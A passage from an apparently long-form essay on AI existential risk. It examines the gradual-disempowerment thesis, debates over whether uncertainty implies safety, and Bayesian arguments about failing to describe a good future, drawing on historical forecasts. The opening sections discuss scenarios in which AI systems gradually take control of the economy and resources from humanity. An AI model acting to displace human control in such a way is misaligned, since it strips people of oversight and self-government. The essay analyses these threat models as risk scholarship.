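Kulveit and his co-authors quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance, in addition to other dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. If he is right, the threat is near-term, but his figure is a personal judgement and doesn't supply the missing evidence.

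### Would societies correct themselves?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper both describe feedback that worsens harms but neglect feedback that would limit them. People have often resisted new technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those workers were. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

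This is a good reason to doubt any scenario in which people do nothing. But strikes work because employers need the strikers. Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 because studios couldn't easily make films without them. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would achieve much less, so past successes are weak evidence about a world in which people are no longer needed. Violent resistance could also become harder if governments used AI to predict and suppress it. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, since the societies that escaped earlier dangers may have been lucky.

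The critical post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. Duvenaud agrees that this is the biggest reason for hope, but worries that people may see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they have before major wars. Governments and companies might also keep the most useful AI for themselves and give everyone else a version that won't help them organise against those in power.

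*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the paper's co-authors, gives a broader reply. When he says that people will lose economic power, others answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that the state may stop caring about them, they answer that democratic culture will prevent it. Each answer is reasonable, but the same cause weakens all three defences (economic power, the state and culture), so they are more likely to fail together than if they were independent.

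### Would ownership and law protect people?

People don't need wages if they own the machines, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that profits from AI would go to human shareholders by default. Governments could also tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Presidents and the heads of AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. The post therefore predicts that power will concentrate among a few people. It estimates that everyone losing power, even though AI systems do what their owners want, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

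Law may offer some protection too. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Defenders of the theory reply that neither wealth nor rights guarantee influence. The English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Voters might keep their rights but lose influence if politicians relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out the laws.

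However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their decline doesn't show that all of humanity could lose power to machines. This objection works against the claim that everyone would become powerless, at least if AI systems reliably serve their owners. But people who own almost nothing could still become powerless. And if a small group could use AI to rule permanently, the result could be a lasting world dictatorship, which the definition of existential catastrophe already includes.

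### Would the result be an existential catastrophe?

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer and safer than they are today, but they control a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, they can no longer afford land, energy or food. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction, but a comfortable life with little influence doesn't sound like a catastrophe. Most people in history have had little say in how their societies developed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it could even be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that are wiser than people and share their aims.

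The answer depends on how AI systems use the resources that people no longer control. In a simple example, the expected value of the future is 100 before the change. If the systems use almost everything for calculations that benefit no one, and people live pleasantly on what is left, the value might fall to 5. A permanent loss of that size would be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition, even if nobody died early or went hungry. If the systems use the resources as well as people would have, the value could stay at 100. Some people would still regret the loss of control, because they value self-government even when someone else would govern better.

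To choose between these outcomes, people would need some idea of how AI could do most of the work while humans kept a meaningful say. Kulveit and his co-authors write that nobody has a compelling vision of such a future, or a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

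## When failure to describe a good future counts as evidence

In March 2023, two bloggers disagreed about what to conclude when nobody can foresee how AI will change the world. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) wrote that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come, and that people today are no better at predicting such changes. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He also distrusted long arguments about the future, because he thought they make people more pessimistic regardless of what will actually happen. In his view, destroying is easier than creating, so a story that ends in destruction is easy to tell, while it is hard to see how a whole working world would fit together.

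Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander objected to this reasoning even though he too thought humanity would probably survive, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%.

The label is slightly unfair to Cowen, who had other reasons for going ahead with AI. He imagined a critic asking whether you would board a plane with no idea whether it could land safely. He answered that nobody can stay on the ground, because Americans' long period of stability was ending anyway, so they might as well get something in return. He expected great benefits, saw no prospect of an international agreement to stop, and had funded some AI safety research. But his claim that extinction by AI is one distant possibility among many, and shouldn't impress anyone very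 much, does depend on uncertainty alone.

### Three routes from uncertainty to safety

Alexander couldn't tell how the argument was supposed to work, so he tried three versions of it. He compared them with a case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what would happen, but it would be odd to conclude there was nothing to worry about.

One version starts from a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. Hardly anything ever threatens to kill everyone, so without a strong argument the risk must be very low. But nobody has a base rate for alien starships, and the base rate for AI depends on what you compare it with. If AI is a major invention, there have been about a hundred since the beginning of farming, and none of them killed humanity. If it is a more intelligent successor species, Alexander counts about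 a dozen in human evolution and says that each wiped out its predecessor. (This is doubtful as history, since one species can also evolve into the next, but he only wants to show how easily the answer changes.)

He is right that people have to argue for their choice of comparison. The record of past inventions is also only weak evidence that the next one will be safe, just as eighty years without a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the yearly risk is low.

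Another version relies on counting scenarios, which doesn't work because they aren't equally specific or equally likely. Suppose someone lists a hundred possibilities, such as that the aliens are scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, or that they died long ago. If the aliens kill everyone in only one of them, the risk appears to be 1%, and a more inventive person could halve it by listing a hundred more harmless ones. But "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story about a religion that requires them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years. Extinction also covers many possibilities, so the chance that the aliens kill everyone somehow could be high even if each detailed story of how they do it is improbable.

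The last version treats any unproven claim as false. Alexander recalls doctors saying early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't, either. It is reasonable to assume an untested drug doesn't cure cancer, but only because people know most things don't.

### The same mistake in reverse

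The reverse of the safe uncertainty fallacy is to reason that the future will go badly because nobody can see how it goes well. In both cases, people use what they can describe as evidence of what will happen.

Langosco (2023), in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, partly defends a pessimist of this kind. He imagines Alice, who expects a catastrophe because nobody knows how to control AGI or how to persuade people not to build it, and because every plausible scenario she has come across ends badly. Bob tells her to lower her estimate, since humans are bad at predicting the future. Langosco replies that whether she should depends on what usually happens when people don't know what they are doing. Airliners rarely crash, and when they do, several things have often gone wrong at once. A new computer program usually fails the first time, and fixing one bug leaves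 others that are enough to crash it. If you ran a company's computer security without understanding its system, your ignorance would be no reason to think the system was secure.

Langosco sketches how someone like Alice might estimate the probability of extinction. Almost every scenario she can imagine ends in extinction, which suggests 99%. She knows her picture of the future is wrong in many ways, but she expects most technical surprises to make matters worse. Good surprises, such as stricter regulation or faster progress in safety research, might together lower her estimate to about 90%.

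This is a good answer to Bob, because uncertainty alone doesn't push an estimate towards zero, but it is a weaker defence of Alice. Her 99% comes from the scenarios she can imagine, and if Cowen is right that destruction is easier to imagine, most of those scenarios would end badly even if the actual future were going to be good. People have run enough new programs to know that they usually fail. To apply that record to AGI, Alice needs independent reasons to think that AGI is more like new software than like an airliner.

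One commenter, titotal, objected that a 90% estimate requires about 97% confidence in each of four steps: people build such systems, the systems rebel, they win, and they then kill or enslave everyone. Langosco accepted the arithmetic but thought some steps were nearly certain once the earlier ones had happened. They were now disagreeing about the evidence for particular steps, which is much more useful than disagreeing about whether uncertainty favours optimists or pessimists.

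### A test with numbers

Bayes' rule shows when the pessimistic inference works. Call a future bad if it includes an existential catastrophe and good if it doesn't, and let "failure" mean that nobody has given a convincing account of how the future goes well. The likelihood ratio is then

P(failure | bad) / P(failure | good)

Failure to describe a good future is evidence of a bad one only if that failure is more likely when a bad future is coming than when a good one is. Suppose you start with a 40% chance of a bad future (odds of 2 to 3). If the probability of failure is 0.98 given a bad future and 0.90 given a good one, the likelihood ratio is about 1.09 and your estimate rises to 42%. If the probability given a good future is 0.40 instead, the ratio is 2.45 and your estimate rises to 62%.

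| P(failure, if bad) | P(failure, if good) | Likelihood ratio | Starting at 5% | Starting at 40% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 5% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 5.4% | 42% | 81% |
| 0.98 | 0.40 | 2.45 | 11% | 62% | 91% |

The argument depends on how often people would fail to describe a good future if things were going to turn out well. The 0.98 is the same in every row, so it can't settle anything by itself. A pessimist who says "of course nobody can describe a good future, since there isn't going to be one" has explained only the first column.

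Cowen's remark about destruction applies here. If a working world is hard to describe even when it is coming, the probability of failing to describe it given a good future is high, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. That is a good reply to someone who infers disaster from the lack of a positive vision, but it doesn't lower the 40%.

### Absence of evidence

A convincing account of a good future would be much stronger evidence than the lack of one. In the middle row of the table, people succeed in giving such an account 2% of the time if a bad future is coming and 10% of the time if a good one is. Success would therefore favour a good future by 5 to 1 and lower your estimate of the chance of a bad one from 40% to about 12%.

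Fossils show the same imbalance. A fossil halfway between two living species is good evidence that they share an ancestor. Not finding one must then be at least slight evidence that they don't, because an observation can support a hypothesis only if failing to make it would count against the hypothesis. But few animals become fossils, and people have dug in few places. Suppose the search had a 2% chance of success if the species are related and no chance if they aren't. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, so the biologists should hardly change their minds. Finding nothing would be much stronger evidence if the search had been likely to turn up a fossil had the species been related.

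Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even though they had little chance of finding it. He thinks such appeals can be justified because they give scientists a structure for investigating related hypotheses. Failure to describe a good future could be useful in the same way. If nobody can say how people would keep any influence once AI did nearly all the work, researchers know what to study next. That failure would be a good reason to study the problem, though not necessarily a reason to expect disaster.

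### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

Likelihood ratios only change a probability you already have, so you need a starting probability. Alexander proposes that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made from two nonsense words. He argues that anyone who gives a different number must be relying on something besides uncertainty and should say what it is.

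His proposal applies the principle of indifference, under which you give two outcomes equal probability if you have no more reason to expect one than the other. But the result depends on how you divide up the outcomes. *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008) repeats an example from the economist John Maynard Keynes about a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. If you know nothing else, each country has a probability of one third. But if you divide the options into France and the British Isles, France has a probability of one half.

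The future of humanity is even easier to divide in different ways:

| Outcomes treated as equally likely | Chance of a bad future |
|---|---|
| A good future; a bad future | 50% |
| A good future; extinction; permanent dictatorship; permanent collapse | 75% |
| Existential catastrophe; prosperity on Earth; settlement of other planets; life much as it is now | 25% |

Alexander rejected this kind of reasoning when he found it in Cowen. If listing more things that aliens might do doesn't make them less dangerous, then listing only two possible futures doesn't make each one 50% likely.

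The rule can also contradict itself. Suppose you are totally uncertain whether bloxors are greeblic and blue, and equally uncertain whether they are greeblic and some other colour. If you give each statement 50%, the chance that bloxors are greeblic comes to 100%, even though applying the rule directly to whether they are greeblic would give 50%.

Even if one division seems more natural than the others, you need a reason to think its outcomes are equally likely. *On Having No Clue* points out that this is circular, since the division was supposed to justify equal likelihood. Norton also gives an example in which neither description seems more natural. A glass contains wine and water, and the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If you spread your probability evenly over that range, there is a 1/3 chance of more wine than water. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and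 2, and if you spread your probability evenly over that, the chance is 2/3.

Norton concludes that complete ignorance is a state in which you believe an outcome, each part of it and its opposite to the same degree, which no set of probabilities can represent. Novack, in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, thinks that philosophers have been too quick to give up the principle because of puzzles like these. Even if he is right, the principle applies only to someone who has no more reason to believe one thing than another. People know a good deal about nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI, and Alexander reached his 33% by thinking about AI for years. He is right that any estimate other than 50% needs a reason, but an estimate of 50% needs one too.

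### The no-alternatives argument

Philosophers of science have studied a similar inference from failure. Physicists sometimes become confident in a theory before they can test it, because nobody has found another that does the same job. From the 1980s, many were sure that experiments would reveal some version of the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Their main reason was that they could find no alternative that fitted the data.

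Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that such failure can support a theory. They make these assumptions:

- Scientists are unsure how many alternatives exist, and the number makes a real difference both to their chance of finding one and to the chance that their theory is right.
- More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
- More alternatives never make failure more likely, and a harder problem never makes it less likely.
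- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Once you know how many alternatives there are, failure to find one tells you nothing more about the theory.

If T is the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F is the failure to find an alternative, it follows that

P(T | F) > P(T)

Failure to find alternatives to a theory makes it more likely that few exist, which in turn makes the theory more likely to be right. This holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as you aren't certain that there are.

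To apply this to the future, replace the theory with the claim that the future will be bad, and the alternatives with workable routes to a good future. Suppose there is an even chance that such routes are few or many, and that the chance of a bad future is 60% if they are few and 20% if they are many. Overall, that is 40%. If people are able to think the problem through, they fail to find a route 90% of the time when there are few and 30% of the time when there are many. If the problem is too hard for them, they always fail. The result depends on how likely you thought it was that the problem is too hard:

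| Chance that the problem is too hard: before failure | After failure | Chance of a bad future: before failure | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 63% | 40% | 44% |
| 90% | 94% | 40% | 41% |

In the second row, failure is better evidence that people can't do the task than that the future will be bad. Dawid and colleagues recognise the same weakness in their argument. Their theorem shows the direction of the change but not its size, and a scientist who fails to find an alternative may only have learned that the problem is too complicated for current science.

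They suggest using a track record to judge which explanation is better. If similar theories in the same field have repeatedly made correct predictions, each probably has few alternatives, because otherwise scientists would have been lucky to pick the right one so often. They admit that this doesn't help with general philosophical theories, which have no record of empirical tests. It doesn't help much with the future of humanity either, since we have no record of many civilisations trying to describe their prospects and how many of them survived.

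### Two objections to the theorem

The assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives seems especially doubtful for the future. A world changing very quickly might have fewer routes to a good outcome and also be harder to think about. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, proved a more general theorem without this assumption. But when difficulty and the number of routes are linked, someone applying the argument still has to check that having more routes makes failure to describe a good future less likely overall. A civilisation with better technology and more places to live may have many more possible good futures, all of them harder for people today to imagine. If the added difficulty outweighs the added routes, failure to describe a good future becomes slight evidence that one is coming.

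van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects to the link between having few alternatives and being right. Having fewer rivals would make a theory more likely to be right if scientists picked theories at random, but they don't. Defending the link by saying that scientists tend to pick well relies on their authority, which is already the kind of indirect evidence that the theorem was meant to justify.

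His numerical counterexample is less successful. He begins with ten equally likely theories, five of which imply some background assumption. When evidence rules out one of the five, he argues that the other four should become less likely, falling from 10% each to just under 10%. But he counts the same evidence twice. Ruling out one theory raises each of the other nine to about 11%, and this already includes the fall in the background assumption from 50% to 44%. (His final probabilities for the nine theories add up to about 101%.)

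The objection is stronger for futures than for theories because routes to a good future differ so much in how easy they are to take. Ten routes that each depend on a dozen lucky accidents offer less hope than one that most societies would follow without planning to. The number of routes would then be a poor guide to the danger, and failure to find any would be even weaker evidence. Van Basshuysen also warns that the argument may not work the same way outside science. In a criminal trial, the lack of another suspect isn't usually enough for a conviction.

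### Finding no reason to expect a good future

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, adapt the theorem to everyday reasoning, such as leaving a fan running all night because you know of no reason to think it's unsafe. They assume that you don't know how many good arguments for a claim exist, and that the more there are, the more probable the claim is and the less likely you are to have found none. They also assume, as before, that once you know how many there are, your failure to find one doesn't change how probable the claim is. Under these conditions, finding no good argument for a claim makes it less probable.

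This reasoning seems to support the pessimist when applied to the claim that the future will be good, but Eva and Hartmann point out that it can also work against the opposite claim. Someone who counts the lack of arguments for a claim but ignores the lack of arguments against it leaves out half the evidence.

Nobody has given a convincing account of how the future goes well, but nobody has described a pathway from AI to existential catastrophe that doesn't rely on assumed steps either. Suppose the probability that no such pathway has been described is 0.80 if a bad future is coming and 0.95 if a good one is, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.84. Combined with the earlier ratio of 1.09, and assuming that the two failures are independent given the outcome, this moves the chance of a bad future from 40% to 38%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a pessimist can't count only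 the failure to describe a good future.

Eva and Hartmann think you can sometimes ignore arguments on the other side. They quote the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson (not the Hansson who studies mere possibilities), who held that the only proof green goblins don't exist is that nobody has any good reason to think they do. If so, there are no separate arguments against goblins to look for. The future is different because good and bad outcomes are both possible, and people can look for evidence of each.

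People can also have a reason to expect a good future without being able to describe it. Physicists were confident that they would find some version of the Higgs mechanism without having much faith in any specific model of it. Similarly, someone might expect a good future because societies often correct problems once they notice them. This reason may be weak, but a pessimist has to answer it and can't do so by asking what that future would look like.

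### What to check before counting the failure

It is easy to count the failure twice. Suppose you put the chance of a bad future at 40%, partly because you have never been able to see how things would turn out well. If you then cite the lack of a positive vision as new evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2.45, you will move to 62% without having learned anything new. If a friend repeats the point and you count it again, you will reach 80%. You can check for this by asking what your estimate would be if somebody had shown you a convincing account of a good future last year. If it would be much lower, your current estimate probably already includes the failure.

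Failure also means little if nobody has tried very hard. Suppose a good future is coming, people could describe it in advance, and each serious attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. The probability that every attempt has failed is 95% after one attempt, 36% after twenty, and 8% after fifty. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but people who have read the same books and share the same blind spots may fail together. So before treating failure as strong evidence, you would need to know how many serious attempts people had made and how different they were.

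A longer search can't help if a good future would be impossible to describe in advance. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it would be. Then the probability of failure given a good future is at least 0.60, however many attempts people make. Even if failure were certain whenever a bad future was coming, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.60, or about 1.7, which would raise a 40% estimate of a bad future to at most 53%. Failure isn't certain in that case, because someone might describe a good route that people then don't take.

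Whether failure counts as evidence also depends on the standard for success. A catastrophe takes only one thing going wrong, so a short account can describe it. Someone who describes a good future may have to explain why no war, pandemic or dictatorship ever ruins it, and a critic can always ask about one more danger. If the critic rejects any account that leaves questions open, every attempt will fail whether or not a good future is coming, so the likelihood ratio will be 1 and the failure won't be evidence either way. It would be fairer to ask whether people who lived before some earlier change that turned out well could have met the same standard.

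## Whether a good future could be foreseen at all

Nobody in 1900 could have described a country that got most of its electricity by splitting atoms. Physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity, and none knew how to get useful power from it. If most good futures depend on discoveries that haven't been made yet, people would usually fail to describe a good future even when one was coming, so their failure would be poor evidence of disaster.

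### Popper's argument about future knowledge

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper claimed that logic alone rules out predicting the course of history. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, an essay against giving priority to the far future, quotes his summary of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
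2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, no one can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore, there can be no theory of history that predicts events as physics predicts eclipses.
5. Therefore, the search for such a theory, which Popper called historicism, is a mistake.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. To predict what a discovery will be, you would have to know it already, and then it would no longer be a future discovery. Popper was arguing against fascists and communists who believed in laws of historical destiny, and he did not think he had ruled out every kind of social prediction. His argument covers history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it, so an economist can still predict that a shortage will follow if a government sets a price too low.

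Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that scientists do make long-range climate predictions. He thought predicting the arrival of dangerous AI was harder but the same kind of task. The essay replies that climate forecasts use physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas forecasts of technology extend trends, and trends stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

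This distinction is useful, but climate forecasts don't fit entirely on one side of it. The Earth's temperature in 2100 depends partly on what people invent and how much fuel they burn, and no physical law determines either. Climate scientists therefore make a separate forecast for each level of emissions, which is the kind of conditional prediction Popper allowed.

His argument also concerns what people will discover, not whether they will discover something. People can sometimes expect a discovery without knowing what it will be, as a company does when it hires chemists to look for a better battery. The argument supports neither hope nor fear, since it applies to future dangers as much as to future solutions.

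### Deutsch on why forecasts lean towards disaster

The physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, holds that serious attempts to predict the unknowable will be biased towards bad outcomes, according to *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, a summary of one of his talks. People can project today's problems into the future but not solutions that nobody has invented, so a forecast tends to include most of the problems and few of the solutions.

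In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch gives the example of Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws. Michelson saw only a remote chance that anyone would ever replace them, and expected future discoveries to come in the sixth decimal place of measurements. Within about twenty years, physicists had relativity and the beginnings of quantum theory. Michelson could not have listed these theories even as unlikely possibilities, although an experiment he had helped carry out in 1887 later became famous as evidence for relativity.

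Michelson's mistake is a good example of failing to foresee new knowledge, but it has little bearing on pessimism, because he wasn't predicting anything bad. In another of Deutsch's examples, the same failure makes a forecast too optimistic. In an interview with Joe Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, he imagines someone in 1900 who learns by magic that nuclear power is coming. That person might predict that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air, because people would need much less coal and oil by the middle of the century. But they could not have foreseen the environmental movement that turned many people against nuclear power.

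Deutsch also told Walker that nineteenth-century writers who speculated about the future were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it. He thinks that in the twentieth century people took a prediction seriously only if it was negative. The nineteenth-century writers couldn't foresee later inventions either, so if ignorance of future solutions always made forecasts too gloomy, theirs should have been too gloomy. The direction of the error seems to depend at least partly on the mood of the time.

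Another of his remarks supports the view that good futures are hard to describe. People can predict how their great-great-grandchildren will live if their society survives and never changes, but not if it keeps learning. Extinction is easy to describe because nothing happens to people afterwards, and a permanent dictatorship that suppressed new ideas would be nearly as easy. A good future would probably include centuries of discovery, so even unbiased people should expect to find it harder to describe.

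### If a forecast is too gloomy, why not raise it?

A simple reply to Deutsch is that forecasters who know their estimate is too pessimistic should make it more optimistic until they no longer know which way it is wrong. They can give some probability to "a solution that nobody has thought of yet".

Suppose you think known methods have a 30% chance of solving some problem by 2100. You look at similar problems in the past and find that, of those that known methods failed to solve, people eventually solved half by new ones. Your estimate should then be

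30% + ½ × 70% = 65%

and if 65% still seems too low, you should raise it again. You can't consistently expect the future to be better than you expect it to be.

Deutsch would reject the calculation. He thinks probability has no valid use for events that depend on new knowledge, and that people should act on the best explanation they have. He accepts a figure for the chance that a body from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, because a well-tested theory supports it, but rejects Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for an existential catastrophe this century. He has a point about the 50% in the example, since the next problem may be unlike the earlier ones. But he then can't easily say that forecasts are biased in any direction, because that requires some view of how things usually turn out.

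So a careful forecaster can avoid the pessimism, but no forecaster can describe a solution that nobody has thought of yet. Someone could be right to give a good future a 65% chance and still be unable to explain how 35 of those 65 percentage points would come about. Correcting the estimate doesn't make a good future any easier to describe.

### New knowledge also brings new dangers

The same correction has to include problems that nobody has thought of. In the late 1920s, engineers developed chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, as safe substitutes for the poisonous gases used in refrigerators. CFCs were safe in a kitchen, but in 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that they could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals.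 No forecast made in 1925 could have included this harm. New knowledge led to the danger, but it also allowed people to discover it and helped them remove it.

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white, meaning harmless or useful, but a black one would be an invention that destroys any civilisation without extraordinary powers of policing. In his view, if people keep drawing, they will eventually get a black ball. Deutsch replies that each white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge, especially fundamental knowledge, helps protect people from dangers they haven't met yet. He therefore thinks people should invent things faster.

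They disagree about how one invention affects the danger of the next. Suppose the first invention has a 1% chance of being fatal:

| Effect of each invention on the danger of the next | Chance of surviving 100 inventions |
|---|---|
| Reduces it by 5% | 82% |
| None | 37% |
| Increases it by 1% | 18% |

A small effect in either direction matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it. The same invention can have both effects. Carl Sagan opposed developing ways to deflect asteroids because people could also use them to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Deutsch thinks Sagan was mistaken and that people should develop these methods faster.

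David Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that all evils are due to lack of knowledge, and that nothing is permanently out of reach unless the laws of physics forbid it. Even if that is true, people may not get the knowledge in time. Deutsch himself says that a little more knowledge of hygiene or irrigation would have saved civilisations that perished.

### Forecasts of famine

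The best-known failure to foresee a solution is that of the economist Thomas Malthus. In 1798 he argued that an unchecked population would double every 25 years, while the food supply could at best grow by its original amount in the same period. After a century, the population would be 16 times its original size and the food supply 5 times. He concluded that hunger, disease and war would always hold the population down.

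There were about a billion people when Malthus wrote. There are more than 8 billion now, and on average they eat better. Malthus didn't foresee artificial fertiliser, modern plant breeding or a change in behaviour. An essay in The New York Review of Books observes that birth rates generally fall quickly as people become richer and better educated. It concludes that people have not finally solved the problem of population, but that solving it is still up to them.

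A century later, the chemist William Crookes did much better. In 1898 he warned that wheat-eating countries would run short within a few decades, because natural deposits of nitrogen fertiliser would run out. But he added that chemists could prevent the shortage by learning to take nitrogen from the air. Fritz Haber showed how to do it in 1909. Crookes couldn't have written down Haber's process, but he could describe a good outcome in outline because he had identified what an invention would have to do.

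Paul Ehrlich had even less excuse for missing the solution to the famine he predicted. *The Population Bomb* (1968) said that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines did kill many people in that decade, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but far fewer than that. By the time the book came out, farmers in Mexico, India and Pakistan were already planting new kinds of wheat with much higher yields. So a failed prediction of disaster isn't always evidence that good outcomes are unforeseeable, since the forecaster may have underrated a remedy that already existed.

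### Russell on nuclear war

Bertrand Russell's forecasts are closer to the present question because he was writing about the survival of humanity and claimed to list every foreseeable outcome. In a 1950 essay, he wrote that one of three things would happen by the end of the century unless something "quite unforeseeable" occurred. Human life would end, a catastrophic fall in population would return the survivors to barbarism, or a single government would unite the world and control all the major weapons. None of these had happened when the century ended. UnHerd suggests several things he might have failed to foresee, including divine providence and the enduring power of conservatism.

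Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, made a more careful argument without a deadline. He accepted that a scientific civilisation might, with luck, survive for ten or even a hundred years. But he didn't expect the luck to last forever, and he thought war was almost certain to come eventually as long as separate nations had their own armed forces. He concluded that such a civilisation could not survive for long unless a single authority held all the main weapons. This authority might be created by agreement or, much less probably, by conquest, if a neutral country such as China survived a nuclear war with enough strength to rule what was left.

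Curnow (2002), in *Bertrand Russell, 'Has Man a Future?'*, reads Russell's book as predicting that war was very likely within ten years without radical action, and remarks that nobody took such action and the war didn't happen. Russell had left out the possibility that the world would stay divided and avoid nuclear war by several imperfect means at once. Each side feared retaliation. Governments signed limited treaties on testing and on the spread of weapons, and set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Then one of the two blocs collapsed without a war between them. At least one person foresaw part of this. In an essay published in 1970, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that the Soviet Union wouldn't survive until 1984. It lasted until 1991, and he wrongly expected a war with China to bring it down.

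The 1961 argument is harder to refute than the 1950 one, because surviving the 65 years since could have been luck. If the chance of nuclear war stayed at 1% a year, there would be a 95% chance of one within three centuries. But the yearly chance could fall. If it started at 1% and halved every 25 years, there would be about a 69% chance that nuclear war never happened. Russell thought people had to abolish the danger or die of it, and overlooked that they might keep reducing it.

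But pessimists about nuclear weapons were sometimes right. In June 1945, seven scientists warned the American government in the Franck Report that a nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other countries might catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. The scientists understood the weapon, knew nobody could keep it secret for long, and were looking only a few years ahead.

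### Jobs that didn't exist in 1940

Most of these cases are famous because somebody was spectacularly wrong or right, so they are a poor sample. In *New Frontiers* (2024), the economist David Autor and his colleagues measured one kind of change systematically, by comparing the job titles in successive editions of an index that the United States census uses to classify people's work. They estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that hadn't existed in 1940.

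Someone in 1940 who worried about machines replacing farm and factory workers could therefore have named the future jobs of only a minority. That isn't quite the same as failing to foresee the work itself, since a new title can be a new name for a familiar task or a narrower version of an old job. The same person could also have guessed, correctly, that many people would end up in offices, hospitals and shops. (None of this guarantees new jobs in future. Work that people haven't yet thought of may also be work that machines do better.)

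The probability that people would fail to describe a good future, if one were coming, depends on how much detail the description needs. For a full account that names the inventions and institutions involved, 95% or more seems reasonable, because hardly anyone in the past could have given one. For an outline like that of Crookes, something like 65% may be fairer. These are judgements based on a few cases, most of which involve a single problem rather than the whole future of humanity. But even the lower figure keeps the likelihood ratio below about 1.5, so a failure to describe a good future can't turn a mild worry into a confident prediction of disaster.

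### Why survivors can't count the failures

People can study these forecasts only because somebody survived to keep the records. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each face a danger capable of killing everyone. Whether it destroys 10% of them or 90%, historians in the surviving civilisations will find that their own has never died out. They can't learn from their own history how often civilisations fail, because it doesn't include the ones that did.

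Deutsch claims that no civilisation has ever destroyed itself by creating too much scientific knowledge, but no past civilisation that collapsed knew how to kill everyone on Earth. Archaeologists can study the ruins because the collapses were local and left other people alive. The record of these civilisations therefore shows what happens to societies with too little knowledge.

Some philosophers think that survival can still be evidence of safety. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he could never have observed his own death. Similarly, more civilisations survive where dangers are small, so perhaps we should think it more likely that ours is one of the safer ones. Philosophers haven't settled how far this reasoning applies to humanity as a whole. Even if we accept it, we can learn something about the odds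 from a single survivor, but not how many others died.

Survivor bias is a smaller problem for disasters that leave witnesses. Two of Russell's three outcomes would have left people able to read his essay, either in a ruined world or under a world government. A reader in 2000 who saw that neither had happened could tell that his list was incomplete. Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors, so survivor bias can't explain away the decades without one.

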